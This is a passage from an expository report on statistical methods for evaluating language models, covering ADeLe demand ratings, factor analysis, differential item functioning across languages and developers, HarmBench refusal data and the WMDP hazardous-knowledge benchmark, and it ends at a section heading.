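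The symbolic test must be harder in some way than the formulation the model does when it solves a problem. One likely reason is that the test requires a single expression for the whole solution, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning can plan one step at a time. The test also requires the model to keep track of the letters. Replacing *x*, *y* and *z* with random letters lowered the 8B Llama's score without written reasoning from 45.7% to 41.0%.

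The marking adds some error too. GPT-4o mini checked whether each symbolic answer was equivalent to the correct one, and agreed with human markers on 94% of 120 answers. One example in its instructions wrongly treats *xz*(1 − *y*)/100 as equal to *xz* − *xyz*/100. A mistake like this would make the marking too lenient, so it can't explain the low symbolic scores.

Cao and colleagues also asked models to write out the formulation of each story problem as a separate task. Of the problems that GPT-5 solved, only 85.6% had a correct formulation. Combined with their other averages, this implies that GPT-5 solved roughly 60% of the problems it had formulated wrongly in the separate task. Either it formulated them better while solving them, or the model that judged the formulations rejected some good ones.

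Solving a problem from a separately written formulation was also slightly less reliable than solving it directly. Qwen3-14B solved 57.7% of the story problems directly and 56.2% from its own formulations. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 53.9% and 48.9%.

Such added demands can distort comparisons between models of different sizes. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four skills, using a more and a less demanding method for each. For analogies and trick questions, the more demanding method required the model to write the answer, while the less demanding one only required it to give the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. For grammar (the example that Millière and Rathkopf cite) and next-word prediction, the more demanding method was to ask the model a direct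 question, and the less demanding one was to measure the probabilities it assigned to words. The less demanding method usually gave better results, generally by a larger margin for smaller models. This relation with size was statistically significant for every skill except the trick questions.

Part of this pattern could come from guessing. A model with no skill at analogies will sometimes choose the right option by luck, but it will almost never write the right answer. A very strong model will do well both ways, so the difference would shrink as models improve, even if the weak ones had no hidden ability. Guessing can't explain the results for grammar, where both methods offered two choices, or for word prediction, where Hu and Frank compared probabilities. Those two results are better evidence that demanding methods hide what small models can do, although the researchers tried only one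 wording of each direct question.

The 31-point difference in symbolic formulation between the 8B Llama and the 32B Qwen may therefore exaggerate the difference in skill. Written reasoning raised the scores of the 7B and 8B models by 11 to 13 points and those of the 14B and 32B models by about 1, as one would expect if the format hindered the smaller models more. An evaluator could measure this effect with control items that need almost no formulation, such as "add *x* to *y*, then multiply the result by *z*". If a model often fails to write that as (*x* + *y*) × *z*, its formulation score understates how well it can work out what to calculate.

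## Rating every question for the comprehension it demands

Researchers can rate how much comprehension each existing question requires, instead of writing new sub-tasks for each benchmark to score formulation separately. Those sub-tasks add demands of their own. If a model does worse on questions with higher comprehension ratings but the same other ratings, weak reading comprehension is a likely cause.

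In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks and 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. They call the collection ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Eleven scales cover general abilities such as verbal comprehension, attention and logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would need for it. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

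### The comprehension scale

Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+, with three examples at every level. These are some of the examples for verbal comprehension:

- **Level 1:** understanding a simple question such as "Why is the sky blue?"
- **Level 3:** following a student's essay which argues that factories created jobs but, "ironically", made city life worse.
- **Level 5+:** understanding a legal document full of cross-references and nested conditions.

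The question about the sky is rated level 1 because it is easy to read, no matter how much physics the answer requires. Technical terms don't raise the rating by themselves. Two other scales involve reading. "Attention and scan" covers finding a known target in a larger text, and "identifying relevant information" covers working out which facts matter. The clause about five small kiwis would mainly raise the rating on the second of these scales.

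The upper levels of the comprehension scale include some reasoning. A level 4 example is a story whose biased narrators contradict each other, so the reader has to work out what happened. The scale therefore separates reading from reasoning best at the low levels, where strong models seldom fail.

Zhou and colleagues wanted each level to mean the same thing on every scale. Their rule of thumb is that about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can solve an item at level $l$. By that rule, only one person in 100 could follow the essay about factories, which can't be right. They leave a proper calibration to future work, and until then, a 4 on comprehension may be much easier than a 4 on logic.

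### How closely the raters agree

GPT-4o rated each item on each scale. It received the rubric and the item, reasoned step by step, and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. Five of the paper's authors then rated 50 items per scale, with three of them rating each item, and met to discuss the items on which their ratings were two or more levels apart.

On verbal comprehension, Zhou and colleagues report an agreement of 0.91 among the humans before the discussion, and 0.87 between GPT-4o and the ratings the humans settled on. The averages over all the scales were 0.83 and 0.86. These figures sound better than they are. The index compares the variance of the raters' scores on an item, $s^2$, with the variance they would have if they picked levels at random:

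$$r_{WG} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{random}}}.$$

With six levels, the random variance is 2.92. Two raters who were always exactly one level apart would have an $s^2$ of 0.5, which gives an agreement of 0.83. An agreement of 0.87 could therefore mean that GPT-4o was one level off on about three-quarters of the items. That is a large error on a scale where each level is meant to be ten times as hard as the one below.

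### Reading an ability level off a curve

After testing a model on all the items, Zhou and colleagues calculate its success rate at each level of a scale and fit a curve:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = s(a - l).$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $l$ is the demand level, $s$ is the steepness of the curve, and $a$ is the model's ability, the demand level at which it succeeds half the time.

The formula resembles the Rasch model, but an item's difficulty comes from the rubric instead of from other models' results, so testing a new model doesn't change the other models' abilities. Ability also depends less on the mix of items than an average score does. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences and solved 62% of the items used for that curve. If the test contained 500 copies of every level 5 item, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be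 4.3.

Most items make several demands at once. To keep other demands from dominating a scale, Zhou and colleagues use an item at level $l$ of that scale only if none of its other ratings is above $l$. One medical item about a 58-year-old man is rated 3 for comprehension and 5 for knowledge of applied sciences, so they include it in the applied sciences curve at level 5 but leave it out of the comprehension curve.

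This rule removes only demands that are higher than the one of interest. Suppose a model reads perfectly and solves 90% of the items with a logic rating of 2 and 40% of those with a logic rating of 4. All the items at comprehension level 2 have a logic rating of 2, so the model solves 90% of them. At comprehension level 4, 20 items have a logic rating of 2 and 80 have a logic rating of 4, so it solves 18 + 32 = 50 out of 100. The curve gives the model a comprehension ability of 4, even though none of its errors came from difficult wording.

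An analyst could avoid this by comparing only items with the same logic rating. In the example, the model would score 90% at both comprehension levels when the logic rating is 2. With 16,108 rated items, such comparisons should often be possible, and they would separate reading from reasoning better than the published ability profiles do.

### What benchmarks demand besides the skills they name

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark tests what its creators say it tests. Zhou and colleagues count a benchmark as *sensitive* to an ability if its ratings on the scale for that ability have a mean of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. They count it as *specific* if the mean is below 2 on every scale its creators did not claim to measure. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both.

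MedCalcBench, for example, asks models to calculate values such as dosages and risk scores from patient information. Zhou and colleagues matched its stated aims to three scales: formal sciences, natural sciences and quantitative reasoning. The benchmark was sensitive to none of these, only to attention and scan (mean 2.0, standard deviation 1.2). They concluded that it tests whether a model can find what it needs in the information it is given, more than medical calculation alone.

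This is a useful warning for anyone who takes the score as a measure of medical arithmetic. But MedCalcBench's stated aims include extracting the relevant facts about the patient, and the translation of those aims into scales left that out.

The sensitivity test can also be misleading. If every item on a test had a comprehension rating of 4, the standard deviation would be zero and the test would count as insensitive to comprehension, although nobody could pass it without reading well. The LSAT, the American law school admission test, has a reading comprehension section, yet it failed the sensitivity test for verbal comprehension. Such a failure could mean that the questions require little reading or that they all require about the same amount.

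The profiles are more convincing when they explain why one model does well on some "reasoning" tests and badly on others. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Its ability was 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K item is rated 2 and 1 on those scales, while typical items in the hard half of OlymMATH are rated around 4 and sometimes 5. The model scored slightly lower on GPQA (59.1%) than on the easier half of OlymMATH (61.8%) because GPQA, although it requires less reasoning, also requires knowledge of science.

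### What changed in reasoning models

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The models trained to reason at length before answering were clearly better at logical and quantitative reasoning. They were also better at identifying relevant information and at working out what other people believe and intend, and these gains appeared even in a model with 7 billion parameters. Microsoft's announcement of the research, *ADeLe*, also describes gains in interpreting what users want, in both o1 and GPT-5.

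Zhou and colleagues report clear gains on some scales, but not on verbal comprehension. The improvement seems to be more in deciding what to do with the information in a text, which distractors test, than in understanding the sentences.

Even this conclusion is tentative. The scale for other people's beliefs is based on only about 300 items. Items that require a model to pick out relevant facts often require logic too, so better logic could raise a model's measured ability in both. The reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer, while the others had a limit of 2,000.

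### Predicting success on new tasks

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should predict which questions a model will get wrong. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor on each question's 18 ratings and guessability. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's text. One was a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to make the same predictions, and the other was a simpler method that averages numerical representations of the words.

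The table shows the chance that a question the model solved received a higher predicted probability of success than one it failed. Guessing would give 0.5. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained Llama | Word averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
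| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The ratings did no better than the trained Llama on familiar tasks, but they did better on new ones. Their probabilities were also more accurate. On new benchmarks, they were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained Llama.

How well the ratings and the trained Llama separated solved from failed questions varied between models. For GPT-4o on new benchmarks, the ratings scored 0.826 and the trained Llama scored 0.740. For o1, the strongest model in the study, the ratings had almost no advantage, scoring 0.710 to the trained Llama's 0.704.

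Microsoft reports an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This seems to be a mistake. The number matches GPT-4o's score of 0.882 on *familiar* tasks, and the measure in the table is not the percentage of correct predictions. On new tasks, GPT-4o scored 0.852.

Good predictions support the ratings as a whole, but they don't show that the comprehension scale measures comprehension. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted success nearly as well as the full set. A rater who gave every difficult-looking question high ratings on every scale would also produce useful predictions.

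### Where the ratings fall short

GPT-4o rated the items, helped grade the answers, screened the items for faults and took the test. The screening is a particular problem for measuring comprehension because it probably removed some sound questions that were hard to read. Zhou and colleagues discarded 16% of the original items because GPT-4o gave them the lowest mark for clarity, objectivity or the accuracy of the answer key. A person who checked 50 of the items marked least clear agreed with 70% of the judgments and disagreed with 22%.

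Another language model could do the rating, since DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human ratings nearly as well as GPT-4o did. But the humans rated how hard the questions are for people to read. Replacing a name with "the latter" would hardly change a comprehension rating, yet it badly hurt the models' performance in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. If models have trouble with wording that people find easy, neither the human ratings nor the model ratings will show it.

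The demands also tend to rise together across items. Most correlations were low or moderate, but the scale for learning and abstraction correlated above 0.8 with logical reasoning and with one of the scales for metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). When two demands nearly always rise together, few items can show which one caused a failure.

The first version of ADeLe has no level above 5 and few good items at level 5. The best models still succeed on some of these items, so their curves have to continue beyond the data. Zhou and colleagues make every curve eventually fall by adding an artificial result of 0% at level 20 and giving it half of the total weight in the fit. An ability estimate above 5 therefore depends partly on this assumption. Profiles now exist for 21 models, none of them a Claude model, and at least one is above 5 in every group of scales. On the project's website,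 *ADeLe v1.0*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence invites other researchers to add levels and items.

All the items are text questions whose answers a grader can check. None requires a model to use tools or follow instructions throughout a long task, so the profiles provide little evidence of how well a model would follow written instructions as an agent.

### Whether comprehension and reasoning separate across models

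The scales treat comprehension and reasoning as different abilities because Zhou and colleagues could think of tasks that require a lot of one and little of the other. Factor analysis instead distinguishes abilities using test results, by looking for a small number of hidden variables that would explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied factor analysis to the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language model tests. Three factors explained 82% of the variance, and they labelled these comprehension, reasoning and core language modelling (predicting the next word). Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.73). Training models to follow instructions correlated with better reasoning (0.44), but its correlation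 with comprehension (0.23) was not statistically significant.

These results are weak evidence for two abilities. The three factors reproduced the correlations between tasks poorly, with a fit index of 0.70 where researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second method gave similar factors, but it used the same 29 models. The labels are also partly a matter of judgment. The "comprehension" factor was strongly related to a test of factual knowledge, and a task that Burnell and colleagues had classified as comprehension fell under "reasoning".

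The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two closely related models, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. They scored 3.11 and 3.58 on it, while no other model scored above 1.04, and they account for 78% of the variance in the scores. The factor may reflect what was special about these two models as much as an ability on which all 29 differ.

Zhou and colleagues point out that Ilić and Gignac found only one general factor. They see this as a basic weakness of the method, since the factors can change when the set of models changes.

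### Taking model size into account

Kearns identifies a different problem. Larger models do better at almost everything, so a factor analysis that ignores size tends to produce a factor that is little more than a stand-in for it. Kearns's *structured capabilities model* includes size explicitly. In simplified form, it has two steps:

$$c_{ik} = \beta_k \log(\text{size}_i) + u_{ik}, \qquad y_{ij} = \sum_k \lambda_{jk}c_{ik} + e_{ij}.$$

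The first equation splits capability $k$ of model $i$ into a part that follows from the model's size and a part that does not, $u_{ik}$. The second makes the score on test $j$ depend on the capabilities, with measurement error $e_{ij}$. Kearns fitted these equations to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They fitted better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor that seemed to represent size disappeared.

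A rough calculation shows how much size could matter in Burnell and colleagues' results. The logarithm of model size had a correlation of 0.70 with comprehension and 0.51 with reasoning. The correlation between the two abilities among models of the same size is then about

$$\frac{0.51 - 0.70 \times 0.51}{\sqrt{(1-0.70^2)(1-0.51^2)}} \approx 0.25.$$

So about half of the original correlation disappears. With only 29 models, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.57, so there may be no relation left, or a fairly strong one.

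Even a very high correlation would not mean that comprehension and reasoning are one skill. Children's shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Likewise, making a model larger and training it on more text may improve both its reading and its reasoning, through partly separate changes.

A model can also be stronger in one ability than the other even when the two are highly correlated. If comprehension and reasoning had a correlation of 0.9, 95% of models with average comprehension would range from 0.85 standard deviations below average in reasoning to 0.85 above. An evaluator who used one score to estimate the other would be badly wrong about some models.

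Correlations across models also can't show why a particular model failed a question. Even if the models that read best always reasoned best, the drop in GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy when Opedal and colleagues reworded one sentence would need the same explanation.

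## Testing whether items behave differently across languages and developers

Examiners use differential item functioning (DIF) analysis to find questions that are harder for some groups of pupils than for others. Correlations between abilities cannot identify such questions. In 2026 several teams applied DIF analysis to language models, some comparing translations of one test and others comparing models from different developers.

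### One maths test in eleven languages

Translating a maths problem changes its wording but keeps the quantities, the operations and the answer. If a model solves a problem in English but fails it in Swahili, the mathematics is unlikely to be the reason. This argument is weaker for tests of knowledge, because a model that learned a fact from English text may understand the Swahili question and still not retrieve it.

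Dhar, Peng and Søgaard studied both kinds of test in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* They gave 102 models MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems in English and ten translations. They gave 103 models Global MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with 400 questions in each of seven languages. They fitted the Rasch model to each language's results separately.

Difficulties from two separate fits are not directly comparable. The Rasch model's predictions depend only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty in the Swahili results would not change them. Zero on the Swahili scale therefore has no fixed relation to zero on the English scale.

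*Anchor items* put the two scales on a common footing. An anchor is an item that the analyst assumes to be equally hard in both languages. Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of −0.4 on the English scale and 0.2 on the Swahili scale. The analyst then subtracts 0.6 from every Swahili difficulty. An item with a difficulty of 0.5 in English and 2.3 in Swahili has a corrected shift of

$$\Delta b = (2.3 - 0.5) - 0.6 = 1.2.$$

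Dhar and colleagues ranked the items by difficulty in each language and used the quarter whose rank varied least across languages as anchors. On the maths test, this gave 63 anchors and left 187 items to test for a shift relative to English.

On average, 48.3% of the tested maths items and 31.8% of the tested knowledge items showed significant DIF. The average size of the shift was 1.14 logits (units of log-odds) in maths and 1.50 in knowledge. If a model has a 50% chance of solving an item in English, a shift of 1.14 towards greater difficulty lowers that chance to 24%, and a shift of 1.50 lowers it to 18%. The same 1.14 shift would lower an 88% chance to 70%.

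The percentages cover only the less stable three-quarters of each test, because the most stable items were used as anchors. Across all items, they come to about 36% in maths and 24% in knowledge. Chance also inflates an average that ignores the direction of the shifts, but with 102 models it would produce an average shift of only about 0.2 to 0.4 logits on the maths test if translation had changed nothing.

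The difficulty rankings of science questions agreed best across languages, so Dhar and colleagues conclude that these questions are the most stable under translation. Yet on the knowledge test, science, technology and maths questions had the highest rate of DIF (45%) and humanities questions had the lowest (24%). These results could both be right if the science questions vary more in difficulty, since an item's difficulty can then shift a long way without the item changing places with many others. But an evaluator who relied on the rankings alone would miss the shifts.

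These shifts hardly change the ranking of the models. Dhar and colleagues picked half of the maths items using their difficulties in one language, then scored new models on that half in another language. The resulting ranking was close to the full test's, with a median correlation of 0.95. For the knowledge test, the median correlation was 0.88.

### A whole language that models cannot read

Like matching pupils by total score, the anchor correction cannot detect a change that affects every item equally. If Swahili wording made every problem one logit harder, the anchors would become harder too, and the analyst would subtract the change. But the same models took both versions, and a model's mathematical ability does not get worse when the question is in Swahili, so the drop in its raw score estimates the total effect of the translation. The DIF results show how much that effect varies between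 items.

Dhar and colleagues attribute the instability to specific items rather than whole languages. Their Swahili results make this less certain, because 69% of the tested items on the knowledge test showed differential item functioning (DIF) in Swahili, compared with 21% to 27% in the other five languages.

A general failure to understand Swahili could produce this pattern. Suppose the models get 88% on one four-option question in English and 40% on another. If they understood no Swahili, they would guess and get about 25% on both Swahili versions. The English difference of 2.4 logits would vanish, so the first question would seem much harder in Swahili, relative to the second. The same would happen with every pair of easy and hard questions, and the analysis would flag many items when there was only one problem. The Rasch model doesn't account for guessing, so it cannot rule out this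 explanation.

### Mistranslations and poor readers

When a translated item is unexpectedly hard, the translator may have made a mistake or the models may read the language badly. DIF statistics can't distinguish between the two. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found many mistakes in MGSM. In one problem, every second glass is cheaper in the English version, but every additional glass is cheaper in the German. Another asks how many girls are *not* in the girl scouts, and the German leaves out the "not". A model that reads German well will answer the mistranslated question correctly and be marked wrong.

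The marking software caused errors too. French writers may put 2.000 for two thousand, which the software read as 2. GPT-5 scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English on the original test. Allowing for French number formats raised its French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions raised it by another 8.4. Its English score also rose by 2 points, leaving a gap of 1.2 points.

The method partly explains this near-disappearance. Peter and colleagues looked for bad translations among the questions that most strong models failed, then retranslated or reworded them until models could solve them. That would bring strong models close to 100% in every language even if some of the original sentences were correct but hard to read.

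Weaker models still had gaps between languages after all the corrections. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored 97.2% in English and 85.2% in Swahili. Every model in Dhar and colleagues' study has fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the study's results probably reflect both mistranslation and poor reading. The largest models may show much less DIF on a corrected test.

Checking which models fail a flagged item would help to separate translation errors from awkward wording. A missing "not" will make even the models with the best reading comprehension fail, while an awkward but accurate sentence should mostly affect those with weak comprehension. A bilingual reader could then examine the items that the best models fail.

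### Three kinds of harmful request

DIF can also show that a single score mixes several attributes. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the HarmBench score measures one attribute, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. HarmBench tests compliance with such requests, and its results depend heavily on the judge's instructions. The study used the results of 81 models on 398 items from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Three other refusal tests on the leaderboard were unsuitable because nearly every model passed nearly every item.

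HarmBench has 199 direct requests, 99 contextual requests and 100 copyright requests. *BenchMIRT* (2026), an audit of 16 benchmarks by the research institute Ai2, gives examples. A direct request might ask for a phishing email. A contextual request might supply an email and ask for a message that would get its sender to click on a malware link. A copyright request might ask for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". The contextual requests require the most reading, and misreading one could affect the score in either direction. A model might fail to detect the harm and help, or it might write something so irrelevant that the judge rates it harmless.

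If a single attribute determines the results, one number per AI model, together with the properties of the items, should predict which items that model passes. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and measured how well each predicted the hidden ones. They used *log-loss*, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the statistical model gave to the actual result. A lower log-loss means better predictions. The last column converts each log-loss into a typical probability.

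| Abilities per language model | Type of item response model | Log-loss | Typical $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Rasch | 0.330 | 72% |
| One | Two-parameter | 0.470 | 63% |
| One | Three-parameter | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three (direct, contextual, copyright) | Rasch | 0.263 | 77% |
| Three (direct, contextual, copyright) | Two-parameter | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven (by subject, such as cybercrime) | Two-parameter | 0.255 | 77% |

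The two-parameter model adds a sharpness for each item to the Rasch model, and the three-parameter model also allows for guessing.

The figure of 0.470 looks like a technical failure. The two-parameter model includes the Rasch model as a special case, so its best fit to the training data can't be worse than the Rasch model's. Yet judging by Stewart and colleagues' other figures, it fitted the training data much worse. Dhar and colleagues had a similar problem with the same software, whose estimation method pushed the extra parameters towards zero, so they switched to another method.

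Comparing 0.470 with 0.258 would therefore greatly exaggerate the case for three abilities. Stewart and colleagues use the fairer figure of 0.322 for their main comparison. The improvement from 0.322 to 0.258 is moderate, but it appeared in all five random splits of the data. The Rasch results, which don't involve the faulty parameters, improve by about the same amount.

Most of the evidence for separate abilities comes from the copyright requests. The abilities for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, while the copyright ability correlated with the other two at 0.45 and 0.60. This is probably because a model can recite only the lyrics it has memorised, so one that never memorised a song can pass the item without refusing.

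The evidence for separating direct from contextual requests is weaker. Without the copyright items, a model with two abilities predicted results slightly better than a model with one (0.278 against 0.293), but the one-ability model was again the two-parameter model that had failed on the full test.

### Matching OpenAI and Anthropic models

Stewart and colleagues then used the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, with three bands of ability, to compare 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. When they matched the models on a single refusal ability, 13 of the 398 items showed DIF at a strict threshold corrected for the number of items tested. When they matched separately on direct, contextual and copyright ability, only one item did.

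A mixed score can cause this. Suppose a test has 100 copyright requests and 300 other items. Developer A's models each pass 90 of the copyright items and 230 of the others, while Developer B's each pass 50 and 270. Every model passes 320 items in total, so the analysis treats them as equally able. But A's models average 40 percentage points higher on the copyright items, and B's average about 13 points higher on the others. The analysis flags items in both categories, although there may be nothing unusual about any of them. If refusing copyright requests is a separate ability, the difference on copyright items should disappear among models with the same copyright score.

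It could also disappear because too few models are comparable. If all of A's models passed about 90 copyright items and all of B's passed about 50, few bands would contain models from both developers. Matching within a category can also hide a real difference between developers if the difference affects the whole category, as Stewart and colleagues acknowledge.

Some differences remained after matching by category. At a looser threshold, which each item had a 5% chance of crossing by luck, matching on the single score produced 94 flags and matching by category produced 50. Luck alone would produce about 20. The mixed score thus seems to explain much of the DIF between the two developers, but perhaps not all of it.

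Closed models passed 78% of the HarmBench items and open models passed 51%, but no item showed differential item functioning (DIF) between the two groups at the strict threshold. The open models seem to refuse less in general, which would be an example of *impact*, the standard term for a difference between groups in the trait itself (Halpin, workshop notes, *Part 2*).

The comparison of 21 with 11 models could detect only enormous effects. Suppose half of each developer's models pass an item. The log of the odds ratio then has a standard error of

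$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{10.5}+\frac{1}{10.5}+\frac{1}{5.5}+\frac{1}{5.5}} \approx 0.74,$$

or about 1.7 on the delta scale that American examiners use. They consider a value of 1.5 large. An item could therefore have large DIF by their standards and go unnoticed, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that an item works the same way for both developers.

### Safety tests that track general reasoning

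Ai2's audit supports the finding about copyright with a different set of models. Ai2 fitted a multidimensional item response model to the results of 100 open models on more than 34,000 questions, without specifying what any benchmark was meant to measure. It labelled the two main dimensions that emerged safety and general reasoning. Results on HarmBench's direct and contextual requests depended mainly on the safety dimension, while results on its copyright requests depended on it much less.

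Scores on BBQ, a test of whether models rely on social stereotypes, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and −0.06 with the safety dimension. In one question, a grandson and a grandfather try to book an Uber, and the model has to keep track of who did what before its assumptions about age can affect its answer. A model that confuses the two men may look prejudiced even if it only misread the story.

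The correlation does not show how often this happens. Larger and newer models tend to be better at many things, and BBQ's own questions helped to define the reasoning dimension, which pushes the correlation up. General reasoning may also include reading comprehension, since the analysis did not separate them. An evaluator could check for misreading by asking the model which man did what before asking the question that invites a stereotype. If the model gets the facts right and still picks the stereotyped answer, misreading is unlikely to be the cause.

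*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats safety benchmarks as targeting different kinds of harm rather than one competence. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) estimates one ability per benchmark for each model, then analyses how those abilities are related. It warns that an item rewarding both harmlessness and truthfulness, for example, would blend the two. A benchmark with HarmBench's mixture of requests could cause a similar problem even if each item rewarded only one trait.

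### Near-tied models from different families

Open models allow much larger comparisons, because companies and hobbyists have published thousands of adapted versions. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) used results from 1,823 to 5,000 models on each of five benchmarks. They sorted the models by name into five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) and asked whether items that favour one family affect close rankings.

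They split the accounts that had uploaded the models into two groups. They used the first group's models to look for items that favoured some model families after controlling for many dimensions of ability. They kept the half of the items with the least DIF, weighted to preserve the test's mix of topics and difficulty, and used them to score the second group's models. Then they swapped the groups and repeated the process. For comparison, they also drew 1,000 random half-tests with the same mix.

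Overall rankings barely changed, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 between the full and shortened tests. The table covers pairs of models from different families whose scores on the full test were within one percentage point of each other.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Order reversed, low-DIF items | Order reversed, random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
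| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

When two models nearly tie on the full MMLU-Pro test, knowing which did better barely helps predict which will do better on the low-DIF items. WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, showed no such effect.

DIF between families explains only part of the extra reversals. In the four affected benchmarks, selecting low-DIF items also caused about 10 points more reversals than selecting random ones when the models compared were from the same family, so the selection must change the test in some other way too. The excess also depends on how the analyst adjusts for ability, and a second method reduced it on MMLU from 24.4 to 9.2 points. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks.

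Wording may or may not cause these differences. Zheng and Yang had two language models label the content of 250 high-DIF items and 250 matched controls, and found no feature that reliably distinguished the two groups. The labels were broad, and no human experts checked them.

Answer format may also explain why an item behaves differently across models. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* compares two versions of Mistral 7B that scored 109 and 113 out of 250 on a task about humorous changes to names. One did about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C. An item can therefore favour one model because of the letter next to the right answer, even if both models read the question equally well.

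### What counts as a group of models

These two Mistral models also belong to the same family, but it isn't clear what a group of models has in common. Pupils learning English share the difficulty that examiners want to study, whereas the 21 OpenAI models in the HarmBench audit share a developer but range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 and differ in size, training data and safety training. DIF between developers could come from any of these differences. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues) compares humans with chatbots, which differ in even more ways. Translating the items isolates reading better because the same models take every version.

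A model's name is an unreliable guide to its family, since a model named after Llama may have learned from the outputs of a model in another family. Zheng and Yang repeated their analysis without models whose names indicated that they were merged, distilled or otherwise adapted from others, and the results hardly changed. However, this check cannot detect relationships that are not evident from the names.

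Many models are also near-copies of one another. The 11 Anthropic entries in the HarmBench audit include Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 twice each, with and without extended reasoning, so they cover only nine distinct models. Models that share training data or a common ancestor tend to make the same mistakes. If the results of any two models from one developer had a correlation of 0.2 on an item, beyond what their abilities explain, the average of 21 such models would be only as precise as the average of about 4 unrelated ones, and so would the average of 11. Stewart and colleagues set their thresholds using simulated models whose results were independent after accounting for ability, so shared ancestry may have produced some of the flags.

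Shared ancestry may explain why these particular models behave differently on an item, but the difference is still real. Ancestry matters more for claims about how a developer trains models in general, because 21 related models provide much less evidence than 21 independent ones would.

The statistical models can also be unreliable. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data the standard methods were designed for. Zheng and Yang cite this paper as evidence that the estimates can be inaccurate when the sample has few AI models or an unusual spread of abilities. Unlike ADeLe's ability levels, the estimates also depend on which AI models are in the sample.

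One partial remedy is to resample whole lineages instead of single models when estimating uncertainty, so that ten descendants of one model do not count as ten independent observations. Another is to remove near-copies at the start. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, chose 114 models so that the correlation between any two in which items they got right was below 0.8. This rule is easy to apply, but it can also exclude unrelated models that happen to find the same items hard. It might also leave too few of one developer's models to compare with those of other developers.

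## Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge

HarmBench tests whether a model will help with a harmful request, but not whether it knows enough for its help to matter. Developers often estimate that knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP; Li, Pan et al., 2024). The final version of *The WMDP Benchmark* describes 3,668 four-option questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 408 on chemistry and the rest on cybersecurity.

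Publishing questions about how to build weapons would be dangerous. WMDP therefore asks about knowledge that precedes, is closely related to, or is a component of hazardous knowledge. The researchers removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and kept them as a private test. Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. This is some evidence that the public questions are a fair proxy for hazardous knowledge.

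The software takes the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability. Guessing would score 25%. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, while one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. The first inference fails if something other than ignorance lowered the score. Developers have less reason than usual to look for such a cause, because they want a low score on this test.

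### Errors in both directions

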